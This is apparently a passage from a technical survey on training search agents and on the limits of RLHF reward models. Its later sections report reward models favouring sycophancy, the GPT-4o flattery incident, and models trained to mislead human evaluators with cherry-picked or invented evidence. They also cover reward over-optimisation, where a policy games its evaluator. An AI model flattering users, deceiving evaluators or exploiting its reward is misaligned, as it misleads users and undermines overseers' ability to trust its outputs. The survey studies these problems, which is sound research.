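Suppose the policy answers "Konbaung dynasty" from the question alone, for an F1 of 0.5, and "Pagan dynasty" after each of the next two searches. The first search earns 0.25 and the second earns nothing, even though the second found the missing link. Like IGPO's probability-based reward, this reward measures progress towards the right answer, which the policy can make before it has all the evidence.

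The table averages F1 over HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue for versions of the method with Qwen2.5-7B.

| Source of the step rewards | Trains on intermediate answers? | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Current policy | yes | 50.35 |
| Current policy | no | 47.48 |
| Frozen Qwen-7B | no | 47.82 |
| Frozen GPT-4o | no | 48.15 |
| No step rewards | yes | 48.35 |
| No step rewards | no | 48.40 |

Neither ingredient helped alone. Step rewards from an evaluator that stayed fixed during training gave slightly worse results than no step rewards, even when the evaluator was GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the evaluator not adapting as the policy's searches change. A strong evaluator such as GPT-4o may also be able to answer the question before any search, in which case even a search that the policy needs earns no step reward.

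The combined gain is about two points and may be smaller, because the full method scores 59.69 on 2WikiMultihopQA in the ablation but 58.14 in the main results, which would lower its average to 49.83. The larger lead over Search-R1 is weak evidence for the benefit of co-training, because the version of OASES with neither ingredient already scored eight points above Search-R1's average of 40.28 on these three datasets. One likely reason for that gap is that OASES trained on questions from two of the three datasets.

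### Taking turns

MMOA-RAG, DAC and OASES do not train the dense retriever. Agentic-R, from Liu and colleagues, alternates between training the retriever and training the reasoner. It keeps one fixed while the other trains, so that training conditions stay stable within each round.

1. PPO trains the search agent, starting from Qwen2.5-7B, with exact match as the reward.
2. The trained agent attempts the training questions again. For each query it writes, the retriever returns 20 candidate passages.
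3. The agent continues the rollout from each candidate separately until it reaches an answer.
4. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, sees all 20 candidates together and scores their relevance to the query from 0 to 100.
5. The retriever trains with a contrastive loss. A passage can be the positive example only if the agent's final answer was correct and its relevance score is at least 60.

If several passages qualify, the most relevant one becomes the positive example. If none does, the query is dropped from the training data.

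The two conditions catch different mistakes. Saw Lu also belonged to the Pagan dynasty, so an agent that read the passage about him might well answer the Burma question correctly, but that passage would score low on relevance to "Who was the father of Naratheinkha?". A relevant passage that misled the agent would fail the final-answer condition. The negative examples come from lower in the ranking, so a second passage that names the father could wrongly be treated as a negative.

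The labels take a lot of compute to produce, since a rollout with three searches needs 60 continuations. They also go out of date as the agent changes, so Liu and colleagues collect new ones each round. The table shows average exact match on seven benchmarks as each component improved.

| Search agent | Retriever | Average exact match (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | E5, the starting retriever | about 39.7 |
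| Round 1 | round 1 | 42.26 |
| Round 2 | round 1 | 44.14 |
| Round 2 | round 2 | 45.00 |

A third round lowered the score slightly. The table doesn't include an agent trained for a second round with E5, so some of the 1.9-point difference between the two agents may come from extra training rather than the better retriever.

Liu and colleagues also compared the final retriever with BGE and E5, which rank by similarity, and with REPLUG. They ran the comparison with their own agent and with two agents that had never trained with Agentic-R.

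| Search agent | BGE (%) | E5 (%) | REPLUG (%) | Agentic-R (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own, after round 2 | 40.22 | 41.74 | 41.78 | 45.00 |
| R1-Searcher | 39.35 | 41.67 | 40.81 | 43.64 |
| SimpleDeepSearcher | 36.87 | 37.17 | 37.69 | 39.43 |

The last two rows give the fairest comparison because they don't use Liu and colleagues' own agent, which had learned to search with an earlier Agentic-R. In those rows, Agentic-R beats E5 by 2.0 and 2.3 points, several times what HARR gained from an answer reward alone. Liu and colleagues' agent also needed about 10% fewer searches with Agentic-R than with REPLUG on HotpotQA and 15% fewer on TriviaQA.

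Much of the improvement seems to come from the judge. Dropping the relevance score from the labels lowered performance by 1.7 points in the first round, and dropping the final answer lowered it by 1.1. This fits the earlier finding that retrievers learn more from grades on individual passages than from one reward for a whole list.

Agentic-R and HARR differ in whether the retriever sees the agent's search history. Agentic-R's retriever reads only the original question and the current query. Including the question added 0.7 points, but including the agent's earlier queries made the retriever worse. Liu and colleagues argue that an agent's queries usually make sense without the earlier ones. HARR's history also includes summaries of what each search found, which may be more useful than the queries.

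#### Matching queries to apps

Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes Two to Match*, alternately trained two language models for searching an app marketplace. One model writes keywords for queries, the other writes keywords for apps, and the search returns every app that shares a keyword with the query. They trained each model with GRPO while keeping the other's keywords fixed.

They handle shared credit with a *counterfactual* reward. To score new keywords $S_i$ for app $i$, they change only that app's keywords and measure the effect on all queries:

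$$R_i(S_i)=\sum_q F_1(q;S_i)-\sum_q F_1(q;S_i^{\text{old}}).$$

$F_1$ combines the precision and recall of the returned apps. Everything else is the same in both sums, so the difference is due to the new keywords. Over five rounds, average $F_1$ on unseen queries rose from about 0.16 to 0.40, with the largest gain in the first round. With only the query model trained, it reached 0.26. The system has no reasoner and needs relevance labels for the apps, but its results are the clearest evidence here that training both sides can achieve much more than training one.

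### Passing gradients through both components

In alternating training, each component learns to suit a frozen partner. *RE3RANK* (Yan, Murawaki and colleagues, 2026) compared this with updating both components together. In its reranker, a generator reads the question and 50 candidate passages and writes a reasoning trace. A separate scorer then ranks the passages by how much attention the words of the trace direct to each one. For the Burma question, the trace could mention Narathu, who isn't named in the question.

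The trace consists of discrete words, which would normally block the gradient from the scorer to the generator. The *straight-through estimator* works around this. If $E[u_t]$ is the vector for the word the generator sampled, and $\bar e_t$ is the average vector of all possible words weighted by their probabilities, the scorer receives

$$\tilde e_t=E[u_t]+\bar e_t-\operatorname{sg}(\bar e_t),$$

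where $\operatorname{sg}$ tells the training code to treat its contents as a constant. The last two terms cancel, so the scorer reads the actual word. In the backward pass only the middle term depends on the generator, and it tells the generator which words would have improved the ranking. The gradient is biased, because it treats a choice between words as a smooth change, but it has low variance.

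To compare with reinforcement learning, Yan and colleagues first trained the scorer on traces from the untrained generator. They then froze the scorer and trained the generator with PPO or GRPO, using the nDCG of the resulting ranking as the reward. The table shows averages over nine benchmarks for 4B models. Recall@3 is the share of relevant candidates ranked in the top three.

| Training | Recall@3 (%) | nDCG (%) |
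|---|---|---|
| Scorer only | 76.35 | 81.83 |
| Scorer, then generator with PPO | 76.38 | 81.90 |
| Scorer, then generator with GRPO | 76.31 | 81.77 |
| Both together, straight-through | 76.70 | 82.23 |

During 200 reinforcement learning updates, the reward stayed near 0.60 while the generator moved steadily away from its starting point. Yan and colleagues think the frozen scorer could only use traces in the style it had trained on. They also point to a low ceiling, since even the best of eight traces averaged only 0.684 on the training questions. That still left room for improvement, but neither algorithm achieved it.

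The result is weak evidence against alternation. Joint training gained only 0.4 points of nDCG over training the scorer alone, and it had the advantage of more data and a higher learning rate than reinforcement learning. It used 38,000 questions at a rate of $10^{-5}$, while GRPO used 3,200 questions, 16 per update, at $10^{-6}$. The scorer also was not trained again on the new traces, as Agentic-R's retriever was. Without a run that used straight-through gradients against the same frozen scorer, it is unclear whether the gain came from the gradients or from training both parts together.

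Straight-through training also needs relevance labels and a differentiable path from the loss back to the generator's words. A search agent has no such path, because top-$k$ search and exact-match checks are not differentiable. Training an agent with its retriever therefore still depends on reinforcement learning or on labels like Agentic-R's. None of these studies tests whether the agent and retriever should be trained alternately or at the same time.

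## Why reward models are hard to build in RLHF

Most of the experiments described so far used exact match or F1 as the reward. Tasks without a stored answer, such as the account of Narathu's reign, usually need a preference reward model instead. RLHF builds that model in stages, and each stage adds problems. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) catalogues these problems and separates those that better practice could reduce from those it treats as inherent in RLHF. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 show that many of them remain.

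### What comparisons leave out

Suppose an annotator has to choose between two accounts of Narathu's reign. One is accurate, and the other reads better but includes an invented battle. To catch the invention, the annotator has to look up the history, but annotators often earn a fixed amount per example, which gives them a reason to hurry. Even with no time limit, people judging summaries in one study that Casper and colleagues cite missed more than half of the critical errors.

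Annotators can also give wrong feedback when they can't see enough of what they are judging. In another case from the survey, people gave feedback on two-dimensional pictures of a robotic hand meant to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, because in the pictures this looked the same as reaching it.

A comparison doesn't record how much better one response is than another. Suppose annotators always give response A a rating of 1. Response B is worth 10, but annotators recognise its value only 40% of the time and otherwise rate it 0. B's average rating is 4, but A wins 60% of the comparisons. A Bradley-Terry reward model would therefore score A higher than B by $\ln(0.6/0.4)\approx0.41$.

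In three well-known RLHF projects, annotators agreed with each other or with researchers on 63% to 77% of comparisons. If every comparison had one right answer and annotators made mistakes independently, 70% agreement would mean that each annotator was wrong about 18% of the time. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimated the share of wrong labels in several public datasets, with very different results.

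| Dataset | Comparisons | Estimated label noise (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 118,251 | 1.44 |
| HelpSteer | 28,264 | 3.58 |
| HH-RLHF | 321,600 | 38.97 |
| SHP | 355,456 | 47.77 |

Labels with 47.77% noise would be barely better than coin flips. Some of what the method flags in the last two datasets is probably disagreement between people who want different things rather than error.

### One score for different people

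Suppose 60% of annotators choose a short account of the reign over a long one. At least three situations could produce this result:

- 60% of people firmly want a short account and 40% firmly want a long one.
- Everyone is nearly indifferent and leans slightly towards the short one.
- Everyone wants the short one, but 40% of the labels are mistakes.

With the Bradley-Terry loss, the short account scores 0.41 higher in all three cases, so a policy that maximises the score writes short accounts for everyone. That is fine in the third case and harmless in the second, but in the first it gives 40% of readers an account they didn't want.

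*Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that disagreement often reflects different values or readings of the question, and cites evidence that majority voting can under-represent some social groups. OpenAI acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on an incident described below, that one default personality can't suit every preference when 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some annotators have no real preference and choose only because the task requires an answer. Better ways of combining votes wouldn't help with those labels.

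Conflicting labels can also change what the reward model learns. In early experiments for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of widely used reward models, mixing pairs with opposite preferences tended to make the models rely on superficial cues such as text format. Presumably the conflicting judgements of content cancelled out, leaving formatting as one of the few features that still predicted the labels.

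### Many reward functions fit the same data

A reward model can go wrong even if every label is right. Suppose the score is

$$r=a\,c+b\,\ell,$$

where $c$ is 1 for an accurate account and 0 for an inaccurate one, and $\ell$ is the length in hundreds of words. In every training pair, the preferred account is accurate and 100 words longer than the other. Its lead is then $a+b$, so the loss depends only on that sum.

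| Reward function | Lead of the preferred account in training | Lead of a short accurate account over an inaccurate one 100 words longer |
|---|---|---|
| $a=2,\ b=0$ | 2 | 2 |
| $a=1,\ b=1$ | 2 | 0 |
| $a=0,\ b=2$ | 2 | −2 |

All three functions fit the training data equally well. Adding more pairs of the same kind wouldn't distinguish them, but adding pairs in which the accurate account is shorter would. Real datasets contain some such pairs, but *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites findings that longer responses are over-represented among preferred ones and that RLHF greatly amplifies even a slight skew.

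### Length, confidence and agreement with the user

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested which cues reward models rely on. They had a language model rewrite answers to strengthen one feature while keeping the rest roughly the same. The features were length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers. The researchers compared the majority's choice with the choices of four reward models and three language models acting as judges.

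The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The reward models disagreed least on list formatting, in about 15% of cases, and most on jargon and vagueness, in more than half. People favoured sycophantic answers about 50% of the time. The reward models did so about as often, but the judges did so about 75% to 85% of the time.

Some of this comes from the training data. When only one response in a training pair used a list, annotators chose that response 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. Annotators' slight preference for jargon seems unlikely to explain such frequent errors on jargon by itself, so the reward models may also have learned to treat jargon as a sign of something else that annotators liked.

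*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, one older and four near the top of the field, on questions with known answers. The older model favoured long answers. Several of the newer ones had the opposite bias, and were more likely to score a wrong answer above a right one if the right one was long. Their developers had trained them on data selected to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

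All five reward models also penalised expressions of uncertainty. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the right answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6%. A policy trained on such scores would learn to sound certain even when its evidence is weak.

One measure of sycophancy is how often a reward model favours an answer that a user suggests in the question. The test includes only questions for which the model scored the right option highest before the suggestion was added.

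| Reward model | User suggests a wrong answer (%) | User suggests the right answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0 | 100 |
| DeBERTa (the older model) | 63.3 | 60.2 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3 | 99.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1 | 84.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8 | 89.3 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7 | 95.9 |

Skywork-Llama-8B led RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark of reward models, at the time of the study. It still favored the user's wrong answer on 31% of the questions it could otherwise get right.

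These biases are hard to remove one at a time. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that correcting for length can push the policy towards other features the reward model scores highly, most likely sycophancy and expressed confidence. Replacing human annotators doesn't necessarily help either. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a Gemma model labelled the preferences using written principles that explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but the reward model trained on those labels still gave sycophancy a positive weight.

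### How training enlarges a small bias

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how a lean in the reward changes the policy. With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the policy that maximises the RLHF objective is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose a user holds a false belief, and the reference model agrees with it 20% of the time and corrects it 80% of the time. If every agreeing response scores $\Delta$ higher than every correcting one, training multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. The table shows the result.

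| Reward's lean towards agreement, $\Delta$ | Agreement with $\beta=0.5$ (%) | Agreement with $\beta=0.1$ (%) |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 40 | 97 |
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| −0.5 | 8 | 0.2 |

The same training can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on the sign of $\Delta$. But real scores vary within each group, so strong optimisation can increase sycophancy even when agreeing responses score lower on average, if a few of them score very high.

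Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favor agreeing with a user over correcting a mistake. They took questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer, generated 64 responses to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

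When the reward models were then used for best-of-$n$ selection, larger values of $n$ increased agreement with the user's mistake on questions with a positive lean and reduced it on the others. The model wrote the 128 responses under instructions to agree with the user or correct them, so the 30% to 40% may not hold for responses written without those instructions. The best-of-$n$ test used ordinary responses, so it is stronger evidence for the mechanism.

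Shapira and colleagues also suggest, without testing it, that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. That person may share the misconception in the question.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

Users who rate their own conversations are raters of this kind. OpenAI began using their ratings as a reward in an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what OpenAI thought had gone wrong.

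The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI initially believed that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. Its account includes no weights or measurements, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed.

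The company's tests missed the problem for different reasons:

- Offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy.
- In A/B tests, a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the other results were positive, and later called this the wrong decision.

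The A/B tests relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had been used in the reward, so they were poorly suited to detecting a model that had learned to please raters. A test based on human approval tends to miss the flaws that training on human approval introduces. Casper and colleagues had described this weakness two years earlier.

OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT gives the model, late on Sunday 27 April. It began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good, and to offer some updates to volunteers first.

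### Responses the reward model never saw

A reward model learns from a fixed set of responses, but training the policy changes what it writes. According to Casper and colleagues, the reward model tends to be inaccurate on precisely the responses the policy will learn to produce. This is a case of *distribution shift*, where a model receives inputs unlike those it was trained on.

The mismatch can exist before reinforcement learning starts. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on different mixtures of comparisons between the policy's own responses and comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. The policy was Pythia-2.8B, a small model. They used a high-quality reward model in place of human judgement so that they could measure the "true" reward of any response.

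| Training pairs from the policy (%) | Accuracy on the policy's responses (%) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| 50 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| 100 | 66.0 | 63.0 |

The reward model in the first row would score highest on a benchmark made from UltraFeedback, but it was the worst at scoring the outputs of the policy it was supposed to train.

Collecting new comparisons as the policy changes reduces the mismatch between the reward model's training data and the policy's responses, but it can also make some of the reward model's errors hard to correct. The policy learns to produce more of the features that the reward model overrates and to drop those it underrates. Once it stops producing better alternatives, annotators can't choose them, so the new comparisons no longer expose the error.

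### Accuracy and reward variance

A reward model that ranks every pair correctly can still be poor for training, because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while a policy gradient also depends on how far apart they are.

Suppose the policy writes a good account of Narathu's reign half the time and a bad one the other half. A test set contains both accounts and a piece of gibberish, which the policy never writes. Two reward models score all three from −1 to 1.

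| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Good account | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bad account | 0.98 | −1.00 |
| Gibberish | −1.00 | 0 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Variance over the policy's own responses | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Gradient of the average reward | 0.005 | 0.5 |

If a single parameter controls the choice through a sigmoid, as in the earlier example of two queries, the gradient is the probability of a good account times the probability of a bad one times the gap between their scores. One update with a learning rate of 1 would raise the share of good accounts from 50% to 50.1% with model A and to 62% with model B. Model A is more accurate, but it uses nearly all of its range to penalise gibberish. Model B's mistake doesn't matter until the policy starts writing gibberish, but then it could matter a great deal.

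Razin and colleagues call the quantity in the fifth row *reward variance*. They proved a lower bound on the time policy-gradient training needs to raise the average reward by a given amount. The bound is proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the reward variance at the start of training, averaged over the training prompts. Cutting $V$ by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times longer. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small steps.

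One experiment used a compressed version of the true reward that kept every ranking but had a variance of only 0.111, compared with 0.314 to 0.630 for the ordinary reward models. Training with the compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, one of the learned reward models worked better than the uncompressed true reward. But with longer training, the policy's true reward levelled off sooner under a learned reward model and could start to fall.

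After one pass, the rise in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from only a few reward models, including the one built to be accurate and slow, so they don't show that accuracy is harmful.

The algorithm also matters, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation and so would give models A and B the same advantages in the example above. But it would magnify a gap of 0.02 just as much if the gap were noise.

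Reward variance also depends on the policy. If a policy wrote only good accounts and gibberish, model A would separate its responses better than model B. In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models, and the best reward model differed from one language model to another.

### Benchmark scores and trained policies

Developers usually choose a reward model by its benchmark score. The first widely used benchmark, RewardBench, became a poor guide as reward models improved. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse results after RLHF.

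Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a harder successor to RewardBench with 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. In five of its six categories, the reward model has to pick the one good response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. They then tested whether the scores predict how well a reward model performs in two uses.

RewardBench 2 tested best-of-$n$ sampling by having 113 reward models each choose among 16 responses to each question from seven other benchmarks. The models' average results correlated with their RewardBench 2 scores at 0.87.

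In one experiment, researchers ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting from a policy that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Reward models with low benchmark scores tended to produce poor policies. But those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, about level with a comparable model trained with DPO, which averaged 60.3 on the tasks. Some of the highest-scoring reward models produced much worse policies. These reward models had started from a different language model than the policy had, or had been trained on a different set of prompts than PPO used.

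Best-of-$n$ is the easier case because the policy doesn't change and only the ranking of its responses matters. In PPO, the size of the differences between rewards also matters, and the policy can learn to produce responses unlike any in the benchmark. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own policy's base model, instead of using the published reward model.

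### Do models learn to mislead their evaluators?

If people approve of some wrong answers, a policy can raise its reward by making wrong answers more convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) set out to show that this happens in ordinary RLHF without anyone intending it.

In the main task, a model read a story of about 5,000 tokens from the QuALITY dataset, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The model was trained with PPO, using one of two reward models. One reward model was trained on people's judgements of such arguments, and the other on general chat preferences. Human evaluators then had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with access to the story.

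Training hardly changed the share of right answers, but evaluators approved the model's answers more often. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with the first reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the second. The trained models cherry-picked evidence from the story or made it up. In a programming task with a ten-minute limit, the model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests, and the share of wrong programs that evaluators accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points.

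Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll challenged this evidence in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), an ICLR blog article. They examined the experiment's code and found two serious problems in the QuALITY task. The reward models never received the story, so they could judge only how plausible an argument sounded, not whether the answer was correct. The policy received a story cut to a small fraction of its length. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question, so the policy had little chance to learn to answer correctly.

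Fluri and colleagues reran the experiment with the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and let the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Access to the full story therefore accounted for most of the difference in accuracy, but the change of model or prompt also contributed.

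The critique is also incomplete, because the critics didn't repeat the human study, the runs with the other reward model or the programming task. They did find that about a third of the programming prompts were also cut short. According to the critics, the original paper's first author replied that human judges in an earlier study had also worked without the full story. The critics answered that those judges had other help, and that the paper never mentions the restriction.

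The original result is therefore weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF produces misleading models. It is better evidence that a policy can learn to persuade when it lacks the information to answer correctly and its evaluator doesn't know enough to check the answer. Fluri and colleagues accept that the incentive to mislead is real and note that it has already caused problems in products trained on user feedback.

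### Reward models for retrieved answers

Like the reward model that never saw the story, one that scores a search agent's answer without reading the passages can't check the answer against its sources. Adding the passages to its input may not be enough, because the annotators who labeled its training data may not have read them either. WebGPT's annotators had short quotations to check, but annotators who receive several long documents are less likely to read them all.

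Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2024) considered such prompts too long for people to label efficiently and reliably. For their benchmark, *RAG-RewardBench*, they instead had four commercial language models rate retrieval-augmented answers, and discarded answers with inconsistent ratings. The benchmark contains 1,485 pairs of answers. The table shows how often the best of 45 reward models chose the better answer in a pair; guessing would score 50%. The last column shows how closely the labels matched human judgements.

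| What the pair tests | Best overall model's accuracy (%) | Correlation of labels with people |
|---|---|---|
| General helpfulness | 85.9 | 0.88 |
| Reasoning over several documents | 77.1 | 0.74 |
| Precise citations | 68.1 | 0.78 |
| Declining to answer without enough evidence | 74.2 | 0.84 |
| Handling documents that conflict | 83.2 | 0.83 |
| Avoiding harm | 91.6 | 0.92 |
| All pairs | 78.3 | 0.84 |

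Citations and multi-document reasoning, which matter most to a search agent, were among the weakest categories. They also had the least reliable labels, so some apparent errors may be mistakes in the benchmark. All 45 models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The benchmark scores predicted results when a reward model chose the best of several retrieval-augmented answers, but *RewardBench 2* suggests that they may not predict results for PPO.

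Citations are a particular risk because they can make an answer look checked when it isn't. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) studied language models that answer questions by searching the web. Given the same search results, the models answered between 2.6% and 76.0% of questions without opening any pages, relying only on the snippets in the results. Answers based on snippets had unfaithful citations 6.4% of the time, compared with 2.3% when the model had opened pages and combined what it found.

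Unfaithful citations were concentrated in wrong answers. On questions with known sources, 27 of 33 citations in out-of-date answers were unfaithful, compared with 6 of 694 in current answers. An annotator who checks only that each claim has a citation would give both kinds of answer the same credit. An annotator who opens the cited pages would catch most of the unfaithful citations, but wouldn't see a better source that the agent never retrieved.

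## How a policy learns to exploit its evaluator

An evaluator that wrongly accepts one answer in a thousand looks almost perfect on a fixed test. But reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more common, including the behaviour that produced the wrongly accepted answer, so a flaw that is harmless at the start of training can ruin the policy a few hundred steps later.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Lambert gives this in *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* alongside the better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

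The *proxy reward* is the score the evaluator gives, and the *true reward* is what its designers wanted it to measure. *Over-optimisation* is training that keeps raising the proxy reward while the true reward stalls or falls. For example, a reward model might learn from short and medium-length accounts of Narathu's reign that longer ones are better. A policy trained on its scores could then write 3,000 words of padding.

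Over-optimisation differs from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and worse on new examples of the same task, so testing on new examples exposes the problem. An over-optimised policy also earns a high proxy reward on new prompts, so testing it on new prompts with the same reward model won't expose the problem.

A second reward model can help detect exploitation. Lambert describes a check in which Anthropic split its preference data in half and trained a 52B preference model on each half. One supplied the reward, and the other only scored the policy. If the first model's score keeps rising and the second's doesn't, the policy has exploited something peculiar to the first model. Biases that run through all the data would affect both models, so this check would miss them.

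### The over-optimisation curves

Measuring the true reward throughout training would take many human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a 6B "gold" reward model. They treated its scores as the true reward and used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of those labels. They optimised a 1.2B policy against each proxy, using best-of-$n$ or PPO without a KL penalty, and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model.

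The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, peaked and usually fell. Gao and colleagues measured how far the policy had moved by

$$d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}})},$$

where $\pi_{\text{init}}$ is the policy before optimisation. With the starting score set to 0, these formulas fitted the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(a-b\ln d).$$

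The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods. Roughly, $a$ sets the early gain and $b$ sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it.

With $a=1$ and $b=0.4$, the slope of the formula for reinforcement learning is $a-b-b\ln d$, which reaches zero at $d=e^{a/b-1}=e^{1.5}\approx4.5$. The true reward returns to its starting value at $d=e^{a/b}=e^{2.5}\approx12.2$.

| Distance $d$ | KL divergence | True reward |
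|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4.5 (peak) | 20 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0 |
| 15 | 225 | −1.25 |

In the last row the policy is worse than before training, although its proxy score is probably the highest in the table.

Gao and colleagues chose both formulas to fit the data and did not derive them from a theory. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right near the start, where its slope is infinite. But they settled on the best-of-$n$ formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$.

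Best-of-$n$ stays close to the initial policy even when $n$ is large. Its KL divergence is $\ln n-(n-1)/n$, so going from 1,000 samples to 60,000 raises $d$, the square root of that divergence, only from 2.4 to 3.2. PPO needed a much larger KL divergence to produce similar improvement and over-optimisation, so equal values of $d$ don't indicate equal amounts of optimisation in the two methods. Gao and colleagues found that the methods' gold scores were much more similar when compared at equal proxy scores, though PPO reached a higher peak.

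Larger proxies could be optimised further before the gold score fell. Under reinforcement learning, $b$ fell smoothly as proxy size increased, while $a$ hardly changed. The peak is sensitive to $b$. In the example above, lowering $b$ from 0.4 to 0.3 would move the peak from a distance of 4.5 to 10.3 and raise the gold score there from 1.79 to 3.09. More training comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. A 6B policy gained less from optimisation than the 1.2B one, yet its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

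#### Why the true reward falls

Gao and colleagues interpret the curves with a classification of Goodhart effects by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant:

- *Regressional*: the proxy equals the true reward plus random noise, so choosing high scores partly means choosing lucky noise.
- *Extremal*: optimisation reaches responses unlike any the reward model learned from, where its scores no longer track quality. The 3,000-word account is an example.
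- *Causal*: a feature accompanies quality without producing it. Well-informed writers may write longer accounts, but padding an account doesn't make its writer better informed.
- *Adversarial*: the policy deliberately manipulates the proxy.

Random noise alone can't produce the fall. If the true reward $X$ and the noise $Z$ are independent and normally distributed, a response that scores $z$ above average on the proxy has an expected true reward of

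$$z\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

above average. With equal variances, half of every gain is real, so the true reward rises more slowly than the proxy but never drops. Gao and colleagues attribute the drop mostly to the extremal effect. They thought their models were too weak for the adversarial one, and warned that the curves might break down for models that aren't.

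The experiment also leaves out annotator error, which is a large part of the problem in practice. The gold model labelled every pair according to its own scores, so the proxies never learned from a hurried or misled annotator. The curves show only the gap between a proxy and its labels, and any gap between those labels and what people want would add to it.

#### Later work on the curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found over-optimisation even in DPO and similar methods, which don't use a reward model. GPT-4's judgements served as the true reward. The formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Correcting for response length changed the results but did not stop over-optimisation.

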